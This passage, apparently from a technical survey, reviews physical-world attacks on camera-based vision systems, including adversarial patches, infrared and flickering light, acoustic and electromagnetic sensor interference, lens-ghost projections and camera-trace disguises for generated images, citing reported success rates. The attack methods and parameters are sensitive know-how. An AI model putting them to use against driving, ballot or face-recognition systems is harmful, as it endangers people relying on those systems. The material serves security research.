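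Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues then adapted the sticker method to YOLO v2 in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018). YOLO v2 divides an image into 361 cells and proposes five boxes for each, so a stop sign can appear in any of 1,805 boxes. The researchers designed the stickers to lower the highest stop-sign probability in any box, using simulated signs of different sizes and in different places. YOLO v2 missed the stickered sign in 85% of video frames indoors and 63.5% outdoors. A full-size poster worked in 72.5% of frames outdoors. Although designed for YOLO v2, the poster also fooled Faster R-CNN in 85.9% of frames indoors but only 40.2% outdoors.

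These results disprove the suggestion that changing viewpoints make such attacks impossible, but they do not settle whether a moving car would ignore the sign. Eykholt and colleagues reported success at distances up to 30 feet, about nine metres, and left moving vehicles to future work. A car at 50 kilometres per hour covers nine metres in about two thirds of a second, and its camera would normally have captured the sign in many frames before that. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026), one group of researchers found that even attacks causing more than 70% missed detections could have no effect on a complete driving system. However, another group found that patches on the road surface could make an automated lane-keeping system leave its lane before a driver had time to react.

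### Why a patch can be large and visible

The usual limit on ε belongs to a particular definition of a digital attack, and a physical attacker has no obligation to respect it. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, abandoned it entirely. Instead of changing every pixel slightly, they replaced a small part of the picture with any colours they liked. They chose the patch p that solves

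maximise E₍x,t,l₎ [ log P(c | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

where A rotates and scales the patch by t and pastes it into picture x at location l. The average covers pictures as well as views, so the attacker does not need to know the scene in advance.

In Brown and colleagues' demonstration, the classifier VGG16 labelled a photograph of a table with a banana as "banana" with 97% confidence. After they placed a printed sticker next to the banana, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. They believe the attack exploits the fact that the classifier learns to give only one label, even when a photograph contains several objects, and so has to pick out the most salient one. The sticker contains stronger evidence for "toaster", as the network measures it, than a real toaster does. When they pasted in a picture of a real toaster as a control, it was much less effective.

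Large areas of strong colour also survive blur, distance and imperfect printing better than faint dots. In a test on a third-party phone app, the patch worked only if it filled a significant part of the image. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) lists a 40 by 40 centimetre printed patch from 2019 that is meant to hide people from a detector and has to cover the torso. Such a conspicuous patch may still go unchallenged, because many systems label images without human supervision and a passer-by may take the patch for art or, on a road sign, for vandalism.

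### Tests on newer systems

In recent studies, attacks still succeed much less often when photographed than when applied digitally. *STROKE* (2026) describes an attack that covers about 2% of an image and needs only the classifier's outputs. The attack changed the label of 99% of images digitally, but only 46% when they were photographed from 20 centimetres away without tilt. A competing attack, IMPACT, was less successful digitally (85%) but more successful physically (52%), a reversal also seen in 2016.

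A vision transformer is a network that divides an image into small squares and compares them with each other. *Vision Transformers* (2025) reported that patches work against such networks digitally, but left printed patches to later research. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) includes a small physical test on four networks, two of them transformers. The test used a real "Speed Limit 35" sign with two printed bars covering about 19% of its surface, photographed from four distances between 0.76 and 4.58 metres. Each network classified all four photographs, and only six of the 16 labels were correct, although the bars had been designed for other models.

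Detectors are also still vulnerable. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports high success rates in real scenes for printed patches that were optimised on two detectors and tested on others. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), patches that hide people worked best at 1 to 1.5 metres, a range more relevant to door cameras than to car cameras.

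Such results are hard to compare. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) criticises physical tests for often being unsystematic and presenting isolated successes. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, use a better measure, the range of views in which one fixed patch succeeds. They reconstructed real scenes in three dimensions from photographs, inserted a patch and varied the camera's position. Across 87 scenes, attacks that succeeded from the original viewpoint often failed outside a narrow range around it. Optimising over many views widened this range.

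Yuan and Zhang checked their reconstructions against real photographs of seven scenes, and the attack success rates agreed to 99.3%. The common shortcut of pasting a distorted patch into a flat picture reached 93.5% agreement. It erred mostly in close, slanted views, where it could predict frequent success even though the real patch almost never worked. Studies that rely on this shortcut may therefore exaggerate the danger.

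A ballot scanner has nearly constant light, distance and angle, so an attacker has far fewer views to allow for than with a moving camera. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) considers a dishonest printing company that adds a faint pattern to the empty bubbles on ballot papers so that a scanner's classifier counts them as votes. It treats changes of up to 8/255 as unnoticeable on a screen and up to 16/255 as unnoticeable on paper. In tests without a printer, changes of 16/255 made all six classifiers trained on the more realistic greyscale data count every empty bubble in the sample as marked. Printing and scanning the ballots makes the attack harder.

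### Did the camera record the objects faithfully?

The cameras almost certainly recorded the stop sign and the turtle accurately. The stickers were physically on the sign, and the photographs showed them. The same cameras also photographed the unaltered objects from similar positions, and the classifiers labelled those pictures correctly. The phone experiment of Kurakin and colleagues is less clear-cut, because the classifier mislabelled 20–29% of the unaltered prints in the three conditions compared above. Printing and photography must therefore have caused some of the errors.

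Blur, noise and compression often restored the correct label. If poor sensing were the weakness, these worse pictures should have helped the attacker. Optimising a pattern over many views helps it survive the camera's imperfections, but the attack does not need those imperfections to succeed. A pattern tuned to one camera's processing might be an exception.

A more direct test is to keep the photographs and change the software. Lu and colleagues ran two detectors on the videos that had misled Eykholt's classifiers, and both found stop signs. In the 2026 speed-limit test, a different training method raised the number of correct labels from six to 12 out of 16, with the same four photographs and the same types of network. Most of these pictures must still have contained the information needed to identify the signs.

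The classic experiments lack a proper reference observer. Kurakin and colleagues kept ε at 16 or below because people perceive such changes as slight noise at most, and Athalye and colleagues limited the difference in colour, but neither team reported asking people to label the photographs. This hardly matters for a turtle seen from close up, but it matters more for a distant stop sign partly covered with stickers, particularly after someone has reduced the picture to 32 by 32 pixels. A person might recognise the sign in the full photograph but not in the reduced one. The fault would still lie in the interpretation stage as defined here, because the resizing happened after the camera had finished the image, but the remedy would be to keep more pixels rather than to retrain the network.

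## Which attacks make the camera record a false image?

Some attacks use light, sound or radio waves to change the image that the sensor or the image signal processor produces. They differ from a sticker on a stop sign, which the camera records accurately. During such an attack, a person standing next to the camera may see an ordinary street while the camera stores a black frame, a coloured stripe or a blur.

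### Signals outside the intended range

A sensor is meant to turn one physical quantity into numbers over a limited range. A camera, for instance, turns visible light of moderate brightness into pixel values. Xiao and colleagues call this intended conversion the in-band mapping. Components also respond to signals their designers did not intend, and these responses are out-of-band. An out-of-range signal is of the right physical kind but too strong or of the wrong frequency, such as a laser shone into a lens. A cross-field signal is of a different physical kind, such as a sound that moves a motion sensor or a radio wave that induces a voltage in a wire.

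Suppose a component should turn an input s into the output h(s). If the input exceeds the component's limit, the output stays at its maximum, c:

output = c for every s ≥ s_max

A signal z of another physical kind can instead add its own contribution, g(z):

output = h(s) + g(z)

Interference that adds g(z) mixes the true measurement with something else but does not remove it from the output. Inputs above s_max all give the same number, so the measurement is lost.

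An attacker's signal may go through several conversions before it reaches the electronics. Xiao and colleagues therefore list seven kinds of physical signal and all the possible conversions between them. An attack is possible if a chain of conversions leads from the attacker's signal to an electrical one. For example, a laser can insert commands into a microphone because the light produces heat, which produces movement, which produces a voltage.

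Besides stickers, the model excludes forged light pulses aimed at laser rangefinders, because rangefinders are built to measure such pulses. The pulses still produce a false measurement, so sensing can fail without any out-of-band signal. A 2024 survey by Kühr and colleagues gives a camera example, the moiré effect, in which a fine geometric pattern interacts with the pixel grid and creates bands that are not in the scene.

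Manufacturers rarely test for out-of-band responses. According to Xiao and colleagues, they mainly check a sensor's accuracy with the signals it should measure, and datasheets usually don't mention its response to other signals. Electronic products must meet electromagnetic compatibility standards, but *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2026) points out that these standards deal with unintentional interference and are not sufficient against a deliberate attack.

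### Too much light and invisible light

Saturation is the simplest way to make a camera lose information. A photodiode can release only a limited number of charges, so its output stops rising beyond a certain brightness. Suppose a camera would record the white letters on a stop sign as 200 and the red background as 90, on a scale that ends at 255. A beam that adds 60 to both gives 255 and 150, which leaves the letters readable, but a beam that adds 200 brings both to 255, and no classifier can recover the letters from the image. Xiao and colleagues note that this attack requires no knowledge of the particular sensor and has worked from more than ten metres away, although keeping a laser on a distant lens often requires a fixed mount.

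Image sensors also respond to near-infrared light, which people cannot see. A filter can block it, but some driver-assistance systems use infrared-sensitive cameras to see better at night. These cameras have no separate colour for infrared, so it appears in the image as red, purple or magenta.

In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) used infrared light to make a bright shape appear on a traffic sign, but only in the camera's image. They placed rotating blades with infrared lamps in front of the sign. The blades made a full turn during one exposure, so the camera recorded a solid disc or two wedges, much as a long exposure turns headlights into lines. The attack doesn't work in bright daylight, when cameras use exposures too short for a full turn.

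The team photographed a stop sign from 5 to 20 metres and tested 12 networks, including the two used to plan the attack, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt small. ResNet-50 mislabelled at least 99.7% of frames at every distance, and ConvNeXt small mislabelled between 40.7% and 100%. With the full disc, the other ten networks each mislabelled at most 9% of frames at 5 metres, but eight of them mislabelled every frame at 20 metres. In a car park, a car drove towards a German speed-limit sign at up to 10 kilometres per hour. Over five runs, seven networks mislabelled between 23% and 98% of frames.

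Two controls show that the infrared light was necessary. With the lamps off and the blades still turning, both planning networks labelled every picture of the stop sign correctly. When the team added an infrared filter to the same type of sensor, the share of wrong labels fell from 100% to zero.

The attack also exploited a weakness in how the networks interpreted images. The team had found effective positions for the disc by running simulated pictures through the two planning networks. When they placed the light elsewhere, partly over the letter S, the same two networks mislabelled at most 5.3% of frames at 5 and 10 metres. In a version the team built with visible light, blue, cyan and magenta discs caused a wrong label in every frame at every distance.

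A bright disc can therefore mislead a network without any infrared light. Using infrared mainly hides the attack from people, who can't see the light that the camera records. The most common wrong label was "No Vehicles", a German sign with a white disc inside a red border, which looks somewhat like a stop sign with a glowing disc on it. The study doesn't report whether people shown the recorded images would still have recognised a stop sign.

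### Stripes from flickering light

A rolling shutter records an image row by row, so a rapidly flickering lamp is on for some rows and off for others. This produces stripes in the image that nobody at the scene can see. A lamp that is on for a tenth of the readout brightens roughly a tenth of the rows, or more if each row has a long exposure.

In *They See Me Rollin'*, Köhler, Lovisotto and colleagues (2021) produced such stripes on seven cameras, from cheap networked devices to semi-professional surveillance models. They checked their calculations on two cameras and found that they could accurately predict the size of the stripes from the datasheet alone. With the most effective settings, the stripes hid 75% of the objects that detectors otherwise found. Common measures of image distortion did not reveal the attack. Other researchers calculate a light pattern to mislead a particular classifier,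 so their attacks exploit the network as well as the shutter.

### Pulsed light and merged exposures

Temporal high dynamic range (HDR) imaging merges several pictures of a scene, using short exposures to preserve detail in bright areas and long ones to preserve it in dark areas. The method assumes that the light stays the same throughout. *Lights, Camera, Attack* (Domeke, Kühr and colleagues, 2026) describes FLASH, an attack that violates this assumption with a pulsed lamp.

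A brief pulse may miss the short exposure completely and fall within the long one. The light added to exposure b is

Q_b = E × (time the lamp is on during exposure b)

where E is the lamp's brightness at the camera. If X₁ to Xₙ are the undisturbed exposures and H is the merging software, the camera outputs

H(X₁ + Q₁, X₂ + Q₂, …, Xₙ + Qₙ)

Constant light adds to each exposure in proportion to its length, as the software expects, but pulsed light can break this proportion. The added light can even make the merged picture darker. A plausible reason is that the software misjudges how bright the scene is and reduces the brightness too much. The experiments could not confirm this because manufacturers keep the details of merging secret.

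Domeke and colleagues tested seven cameras in a dark indoor set-up and a driver-assistance device in a parked car. Indoors, they compared the attack with two controls. They used continuous light, matched to the attack lamp's measured brightness at the camera, to test the effect of extra light by itself, and random flashing to test whether any irregular light would have the same effect as the attack. They counted a frame as extremely dark if it was at least 80% darker than the control.

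| Camera | Extremely dark frames, against continuous light | Extremely dark frames, against random flashing |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 50.0% | 24.9% |
| Wyze Battery Cam Pro | 33.7% | 33.5% |
| Raspberry Pi Camera Module 3 | 0.0% | 8.0% |
| Raspberry Pi HQ (no merging) | 1.0% | 6.3% |
| Raspberry Pi AI Camera | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Kodak PixPro FZ45 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| onn Indoor Camera | 0.0% | 0.0% |

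The Wyze surveillance camera gives the clearest evidence that timing matters. Continuous light raised its median brightness from 11.2 to 68.2 units and random flashing raised it to 81.5, but the attack lowered it to 9.0. The camera automatically switched on its spotlight or infrared lamp, as it does when visibility is poor, in all ten attack trials. It did so in none of the ten trials with continuous light or the ten with random flashing.

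The iPhone result is less specific to the attack. The attack's rate of extreme darkening, relative to the control, was only half as high when the control was random flashing as when it was continuous light, so part of the effect may come from flashing in general. The phone's picture also collapsed only intermittently, and its median brightness was higher under attack than in either control.

The Raspberry Pi HQ camera took single exposures and did not merge them, yet 27.0% of its frames lost at least half their brightness compared with continuous light, and 30.3% did compared with random flashing. Pulsed light can therefore disturb a camera in ways that do not depend on merging exposures. Faulty merging is the best explanation for the Wyze camera's behaviour, but the evidence is indirect because the team saw only the finished images.

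Ordinary lighting greatly weakened the attack. On the iPhone, it changed the median brightness by about 60 units in darkness but by less than 5 at 239 lux, roughly the light in a dim office. The effect also fell by about four fifths as the lamp moved from two to eight metres away.

For the driving test, the team placed the lamp three metres in front of a parked car with a comma 3X, a device that runs the driver-assistance software OpenPilot. In 23.0% of frames, the area around a traffic cone lost at least half its brightness. In the worst frame, the cone's contrast with its background, measured relative to image noise, fell by 90.8%. A speed-limit sign and a pedestrian became brighter instead, with glare around them. OpenPilot normally displayed a green path on an empty road and a red one when an object blocked the way, but under attack it displayed neither. Because the car was parked and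 the team did not examine the software's internal decisions, the test does not show how a moving car would react.

Domeke and colleagues also tested a defence that checks each exposure's brightness before merging and discards any that doesn't fit. It found the corrupted exposure in all 756 simulated night scenes, never rejected a clean one, and reduced the median brightness error from 60.46% to 12.60%. This was an easy test, because the corruption always affected only the longest of three exposures. The defence has not run inside a commercial camera, and sudden harmless changes in light could also trigger it.

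### Sound that moves the picture

An attacker can use sound to blur images from the many phones and cameras that contain an image stabiliser. The stabiliser uses motion sensors to measure how the camera shakes, then shifts the lens or the image in the opposite direction. Each sensor contains a small mass on a flexible mount. Sound at the mass's natural frequency makes it vibrate, so the sensor registers movement even when the camera is still. The stabiliser then compensates for this false movement and blurs the picture.

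Ji, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Poltergeist*, calculated the blur that a false reading causes. If the sensor wrongly registers a sideways acceleration a, the image shifts during the exposure by

L = f · a · T² / (2u)

where f is the lens's focal length, T the exposure time and u the distance to the object. Doubling the exposure time quadruples the shift, and nearby objects blur more than distant ones. Each pixel of the blurred image is the average of the values that passed over it. A white line one pixel wide on a black background, smeared across five pixels, becomes a dark grey band with a fifth of the original brightness. Fine detail is lost in this way, while large shapes may survive.

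Researchers tested the attack on a phone with an image stabiliser in a moving car, with the loudspeaker about ten centimetres away. A detector then analysed the phone's videos, and the attack hid a chosen person or car from it in 98.3% of frames on average. The attack had not been tested on a car's own cameras.

An attacker can also use sound to shake a camera that has no stabiliser. In *Giving AI a Headache*, Villavicencio-Garduño, Eren and colleagues (2026) fixed a webcam to a loudspeaker and filmed 100 photographs on a screen while playing low tones. They chose tones that visibly distorted the picture, without tuning them to the object detector. In the two most effective frequency ranges, the detection rate dropped by nearly 10%. The detector also gave wrong labels and detected objects that were not there, in one case labelling part of a road as a person.

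The much smaller effect does not show how much optimising an attack helps, because the camera, the detector and the way the sound reached the camera also differed. The webcam was fixed to the loudspeaker, so vibrations could pass into it without travelling through the air. Villavicencio-Garduño and colleagues suggest that low tones could work from further away than ultrasound, but did not test this.

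Sound can also turn the whole camera. *Banshee* (2026) describes an attack on cameras with a gimbal, a motorised mount that keeps them steady. The resulting motion is much larger than ordinary blur and can make tracking software switch from one target to another. Each image may then accurately show the wrong part of the scene, so examining images one by one might not reveal the attack.

### Electromagnetic interference and face recognition

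Every wire in a camera can act as an antenna. A radio field induces a voltage in the wire, which can change the pixel signals or disturb the readout timing before the image is finished. Xiao and colleagues note that such attacks usually work only at short range and require the attacker to know which frequencies a particular device responds to.

An attacker's control over the false image depends on the type of sensor. *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2025) reports that earlier attacks could insert arbitrary patterns, with control over individual pixels, into images from CCD sensors, an older type still common in science and industry. Attacks on CMOS sensors, the type in most phones, are less precise and typically produce coloured strips and noise.

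Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition*, tested how such artefacts affect face recognition. They showed pictures of 50 people on a laptop and filmed the screen with an unmodified phone, once normally and once with an interference source within three centimetres of it. The interference added faint vertical lines of changing colour. They chose the interference by looking for visible distortion and did not optimise it against any face-recognition model.

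Seven programs, called matchers, then compared the faces. A matcher converts each face into a list of numbers and accepts two pictures as the same person if their lists are similar enough. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that it wrongly accepts, and the false non-match rate is the share of comparisons of the same person that it wrongly rejects. With the threshold set for a false match rate of 0.1%, the matchers had these false non-match rates:

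| Matcher | Without interference | With interference |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-Face | 5.2% | 7.6% |
| SFace | 6.1% | 8.1% |
| GhostFaceNet | 6.0% | 8.4% |
| buffalo_l | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| antelopev2 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| VeriLook | 0.0% | 22.0% |
| DINOv3 | 0.7% | 100.0% |

The rise to 100% therefore applies to only one matcher, which is based on DINOv3, Meta's general-purpose image model. At two looser thresholds, its rate was 98.3% and 73.2%. VeriLook, a commercial product, failed on every frame for 11 of the 50 people. The small increases for VGG-Face, SFace and GhostFaceNet are not convincing, because their results under interference had standard deviations of about 20 percentage points.

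All seven matchers received the same disturbed recordings and two made no errors, so the images must still have contained the information needed to recognise these people. The interference entered through the camera, but DINOv3's errors were mainly failures of interpretation. Fitzsimmons and Czajka credit ArcFace, a training method that separates different people's faces more strictly, for the resistance of buffalo_l and antelopev2. GhostFaceNet also uses ArcFace but still made errors, which they attribute to its much smaller network. They did not test this explanation separately.

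Several features of the set-up limit what these rates say about unlocking a phone or passing a border gate:

- The experiment used one phone model and filmed faces on a screen, with no live people.
- The matchers compared frames from the same eight-second clip with each other. A real system would compare a new picture with an undisturbed one stored earlier, which could give a higher or lower error rate.
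- The thresholds came from only 1,225 comparisons between different people. A false match rate of 0.1% corresponds to about one of them, so a single pair of similar faces could shift the threshold.

Fitzsimmons and Czajka also report that some matchers accepted disturbed faces as somebody else. At a false match rate of 5%, this happened to 88–96% of the people with VGG-Face, SFace and GhostFaceNet. That sounds alarming, but such a loose threshold would produce many false matches anyway. If each comparison with the other 49 people had an independent 5% chance of a false match, the chance of at least one would be

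1 − 0.95⁴⁹ ≈ 92%

The study gives no corresponding figure for undisturbed pictures, so these results are weak evidence that interference helps someone to impersonate another person.

### Missing objects and false objects

Hiding an object requires much less control than creating a false one. Many different blurs, stripes or floods of light can destroy enough of a car's outline to hide it, but to make the camera record a car that isn't there, an attacker has to put the right shapes and colours in the right places. In the phone experiment, Ji and colleagues hid objects in 98.3% of frames but created a chosen false object in only 43.7% and changed one object into another in 43.1%. The rate for false objects ranged from 17.1% for a truck to 75.7% for a bus, each measured in a single five-second video, so the 43.7% average is only a rough guide.

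An attack can make a detector find an object that isn't there without producing a convincing picture of it. In preliminary tests with simulated blur, a detector found a person, a boat and a car in images that Ji and colleagues describe as meaningless to a human. The blur misrepresented the scene, but it didn't look like a person, so the detector made a further error. The team had used the detectors' outputs to choose blurs for the attack. This fits Xiao and colleagues' conclusion that noisy sensor data often fails to produce a particular wrong answer unless the attacker also exploits weaknesses in the network.

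An attacker who could control individual pixels would not need such a weakness. *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* illustrates an attack on a CCD sensor with a simulated image of a false white car on a road. A person would also see a car in that image, so a better classifier would not help, just as it would not have helped against the stop sign forged on a car's internal network.

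Simple objects can be faked with less precision. A traffic light is basically a coloured spot at a known place, so a coarse change of colour may be enough to turn red into green. Domeke and colleagues list previous attacks that used the rolling shutter to imitate traffic-light signals. A false signal can be more dangerous than a black image. The Wyze camera responded to darkness by switching on a lamp, but a false green light looks like normal input, with no obvious sign of an attack.

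## When does an attack need both the camera and the classifier?

Stripes, glare and blur give an attacker only rough control over an image, whereas a digital attack adjusts every pixel. In a joint attack, a sensor effect limits what the attacker can put into the image, and the attacker uses the classifier's gradients or outputs to choose the most damaging option within that limit.

### Searching over physical settings

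In a digital attack, the attacker searches for a perturbation δ. In a joint attack, the attacker searches for physical settings p, such as the colour and brightness of a lamp:

minimise E[ J(f(S(scene, p)), t) ] over all p in P

Here S(scene, p) is the finished image the camera produces under settings p, and t is the label the attacker wants. The loss J is low when the classifier f gives t a high score. P contains only the settings the equipment can achieve, and E averages over whatever the attacker cannot control, such as the exact viewpoint.

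To calculate a gradient for p, the attacker needs a model of the camera as well as the classifier's weights. The effect of a small change in one setting is a sum over all pixels i:

change in score ≈ Σᵢ (change in score per unit of xᵢ) × (change in xᵢ)

The classifier determines the first factor, and the camera determines the second. A setting has no effect if the camera doesn't register it or if it only changes pixels in ways that don't affect the classifier's output.

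An attack inside the optics shows how much the choice of settings matters. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Light Lies*, placed a spatial light modulator between a camera's lens and its sensor. This device delays different parts of the light by different amounts, which slightly changes how the image forms. Some microscopes and holographic systems contain one, but ordinary cameras don't. In a simulation with 1,000 photographs, the team compared optimised delays with random delays that distorted the pictures about as much on average. The classifiers gave these shares of correct labels:

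| Classifier | No attack | Random delays | Optimised delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 89.6% | 89.4% | 33.4% |
| VGG16 | 84.0% | 82.8% | 26.0% |
| MobileNetV3 | 86.0% | 86.0% | 32.3% |

The team then built the system and photographed ten real objects, including a screwdriver and a ping-pong ball. ResNet50 and VGG16 mislabelled all ten under attack. Ordinary lens faults such as defocus, at a similar level of distortion, caused no errors with ResNet50 and one with VGG16. The optimised delays were also specific to a network. VGG16 correctly labelled 79.2% of the pictures altered to mislead ResNet50, and MobileNetV3 correctly labelled 84.0%. The optics introduced the change, but the errors depended on the particular classifier's weights, so the weakness was mainly in interpretation.

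### A false sign in a lens reflection

When a bright light shines into a camera, some of it bounces between the glass surfaces of the lens and appears elsewhere in the picture as pale polygons, called ghosts. In *GhostImage*, Man, Li and Gerdes (2020) used a projector to fill a ghost with a coloured pattern. Because a ghost and its light source usually appear in different places, the pattern can cover a road sign in the image while the projector stands to one side.

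Automatic exposure control strengthens the effect. The camera responds to the extra light by darkening the whole picture, including the real sign. In simplified form, the team's model of the camera is

image = γ × (scene + ghost), with γ = L_env / (L_env + L_proj)

where L_env and L_proj are the amounts of light that reach the camera from the surroundings and from the projector. For the paper's indoor example of 300 and 400 lux, γ is 300/700, or about 0.43. The real sign therefore loses more than half its brightness, and the ghost stands out more.

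A creation attack makes the system report a sign that isn't there, and an alteration attack changes the label of a real one. Man and colleagues first considered an attacker who knows the camera but not the classifier, and who simply projects a reduced picture of the desired sign. The classifier distinguished eight American road signs and was 96% accurate on ordinary test images. It gave the attacker's chosen label at these rates:

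| Distance | Pattern size | Creation | Alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 32 × 32 | 41% | 33% |
| 2 m | 16 × 16 | 36% | 33% |
| 3 m | 8 × 8 | 34% | 34% |
| 4 m | 4 × 4 | 15% | 10% |
| 5 m | 2 × 2 | 10% | 0% |

The creation attack had practically stopped working at four metres, since random choice among eight signs would give the desired one 12.5% of the time. At shorter distances, the camera and projector caused much of the loss. When the team added patterns of the one-metre size directly to image files, the attack succeeded in 98% of cases.

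The team then assumed an attacker who also knows the classifier's weights and uses the camera model to optimise the pattern. In simulation, creation attacks succeeded every time, even with a pattern of only 2 × 2 blocks. With a real projector, the success rate fell slightly with distance but remained far higher than without optimisation. Alteration attacks were harder, particularly from three metres, because the real sign was still visible beneath the ghost and the two didn't line up perfectly.

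Knowing the classifier helped most when the ghost was too coarse to show a recognisable sign. However, the classifier may not always have been wrong about the recorded image. At higher resolutions, the optimised patterns for road signs resembled the real signs. The pattern for "added lane", for example, had two vertical bars. A person might also read such a picture as a faint sign, in which case the failure would be one of sensing. The patterns that misled classifiers of ordinary photographs looked random, which suggests a failure of interpretation.

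An attacker also needs more control to produce a chosen label than to produce any wrong label. In simulated alteration attacks on an ImageNet classifier with 1,000 classes, patterns of at least 15 × 15 coloured blocks produced the chosen label almost every time, but success dropped sharply at 10 × 10 and below. A single block was enough to produce a wrong label in 50% of cases, and a 3 × 3 pattern was enough in all cases.

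Outdoors, the team put the camera on the bonnet of a car at a junction, about four metres from the projector. The alteration attack failed completely at noon but succeeded in 51% of cases at dusk and 42.9% at night. At dusk and at night, it made the classifier label a stop sign as "yield" every time. These rates may understate the danger, because the team reused its indoor camera model without retraining it. But the ghost has to cover the sign almost completely, so an attacker would have to track the camera of a moving car very accurately.

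### Stripes chosen for one label

Flickering light can hide objects from a detector by covering them with stripes. Sayles, Hooda and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Perturbations*, attempted something harder, which was to make a classifier give a particular wrong label. They modelled the picture as

image = picture in ordinary light + picture in the lamp's light × g(row)

where g is the lamp's average brightness while the camera exposes that row. It has separate values for red, green and blue, but every pixel in a row shares them. For a picture with 224 rows, the attacker can therefore adjust roughly 224 × 3 = 672 numbers, compared with 150,528 in a digital attack. The attacker also doesn't know when the camera will start its exposure, so the stripes have to work at any height in the picture.

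With so little control, the team could not force the classifier to output arbitrary labels. They briefly ran an untargeted attack on each object and chose their targets from the unrelated classes that scored highest. In simulation, the classifier labeled a coffee mug "perfume" in 99% of views, but it labeled a rifle "binoculars" in only 35%.

The team then photographed a real mug with a phone under the flickering light. At an exposure of 1/2000 of a second, the classifier labelled it "perfume" in 84% of 167 pictures, and at 1/750, in 72% of 194. It labelled the mug correctly in every picture taken without the attack. The attack stopped working at exposures longer than 1/250 of a second, because each row then averages over more of the flicker and the stripes fade. Brighter surroundings also weakened the attack.

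A camera with a long exposure would prevent this attack without any change to the classifier. But the label "perfume" depends on the classifier as well as the stripes, since the attacker had to find a label that this classifier would give to a striped mug.

### Fooling one camera but not another

The experiments by Phan and colleagues isolate the camera's contribution, because they kept the classifier the same and changed only the image signal processor or the lens. For an attack on one ISP, S_A, they looked for a small change δ to the raw image r that minimises

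J(f(S_A(r + δ)), t) + Σᵢ J(f(Sᵢ(r + δ)), f(Sᵢ(r)))

The term with S_A pushes the classifier towards the wrong label t when the targeted ISP processes the image. The sum penalises any change in the classifier's scores when the other ISPs, Sᵢ, process it.

They displayed 1,000 ImageNet pictures on a monitor and photographed them. They then added the perturbations to the raw images and passed the results through four ISPs. Two were commercial chips, one was a program that only did demosaicing, and one was a program that also smoothed the picture. A single ResNet-101 classified all the outputs. The table shows how often the attack produced its chosen label behind the targeted ISP, and how often it caused errors behind the other three:

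| Targeted ISP | Success without the sum | Errors behind the others | Success with the sum | Errors behind the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movidius Myriad 2 | 93.5% | 28.4–39.7% | 92.2% | 0.0–4.3% |
| ARM Mali C71 | 94.4% | 14.5–34.3% | 93.8% | 0.0–4.8% |
| Demosaicing and smoothing | 97.3% | 18.9–94.3% | 97.3% | 0.0–4.7% |
| Demosaicing only | 98.2% | 23.3–40.4% | 98.2% | 0.0–4.8% |

The sum made the most striking difference with the two programs. Without it, attacks on the smoothing program also fooled the classifier behind the simpler one in 94.3% of cases. With it, that rate fell to 0.0%, and the attacks still worked just as well on the smoothing program. The classifier still made a few errors behind the commercial chips, probably because the team could only approximate the chips' secret processing with a neural network.

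A simplified linear example explains how such a selective attack is possible. Let matrices A and B stand for two ISPs, and let the classifier have a single score with weights w. A change δ to the raw image then moves the score by

a · δ behind ISP A, with a = Aᵀw

b · δ behind ISP B, with b = Bᵀw

The attacker chooses a change δ at right angles to b, so the score behind B stays the same. This change can still move the score behind A, unless a and b point in the same or opposite directions. Suppose a and b are 26 degrees apart, which gives a cosine of 0.9. The best selective change then has √(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 0.44 times the effect behind A of the best unrestricted change of the same length. Even with two cameras this similar, the attacker can match the unrestricted effect behind A, without affecting the score behind B, by making the selective change about 2.3 times as large.

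The weights w appear in both a and b, so if the classifier barely responded to small changes, the attack would fail behind either ISP. The ISP therefore determines which changes to the raw image are harmful, but that isn't evidence of a defect in the ISP. Phan and colleagues noticed that the other ISPs produced perturbations with a similar large-scale structure, which the classifier disregarded. They conclude that hardware ISPs are themselves open to attack. This is true in that an attacker can exploit differences between ISPs, but the wrong label still arises in the classifier. The comparison used only one classifier, so it can't show how much a different one would have helped.

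An attack can also target cameras with a particular lens. In another experiment, all the cameras used the same ISP but had one of two lenses, and the team altered the picture on the monitor instead of the raw image. The attack succeeded in 90% of cases with the targeted lens and caused errors in fewer than 10% of cases with the other.

On the project's web page, Phan and colleagues also report that an attack calculated as if the camera preserved the pattern perfectly succeeded in 0.1% of cases, while one that modelled the lens, sensor and ISP succeeded in up to 95%. Both attacks had the same limit on how much they could change each pixel, though the second was more visible. Low success rates in physical tests may therefore partly reflect a poor model of the camera rather than a robust classifier.

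### Camera traces as a disguise

Deepfake detectors judge whether a picture came from a camera or an image generator, so traces of camera processing can be evidence that a picture is genuine. In *ISPCloak*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) add imitations of these traces to generated pictures without using a real camera. They argue that noise grows with brightness in photographs but is roughly constant in generated pictures. Their program weakens some traces of the generator and uses a neural network to convert the picture into an imitation of a raw image. It then adds simulated sensor noise and converts the result into a finished picture.

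The program doesn't use a detector's gradients or outputs. On 8,000 generated pictures, it still succeeded 86.6% of the time against the detector AIDE, 81.5% against SAFE, 81.2% against C2P-CLIP and 59.1% against LGrad.

In tests with parts of the program switched off, camera processing raised the success rate against SAFE from 62.7% to 81.5% when noise was also used, but only from 38.4% to 39.3% without noise. However, noise and processing together also changed the pictures nearly three times as much as noise alone, which could account for some of the improvement.

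Another result fits poorly with Zhao and colleagues' explanation. With processing switched on, noise that did not depend on brightness reached 80.6% by itself, while noise that grew with brightness reached only 46.3%. Accurately imitating how light produces noise therefore seems to matter less than they suggest.

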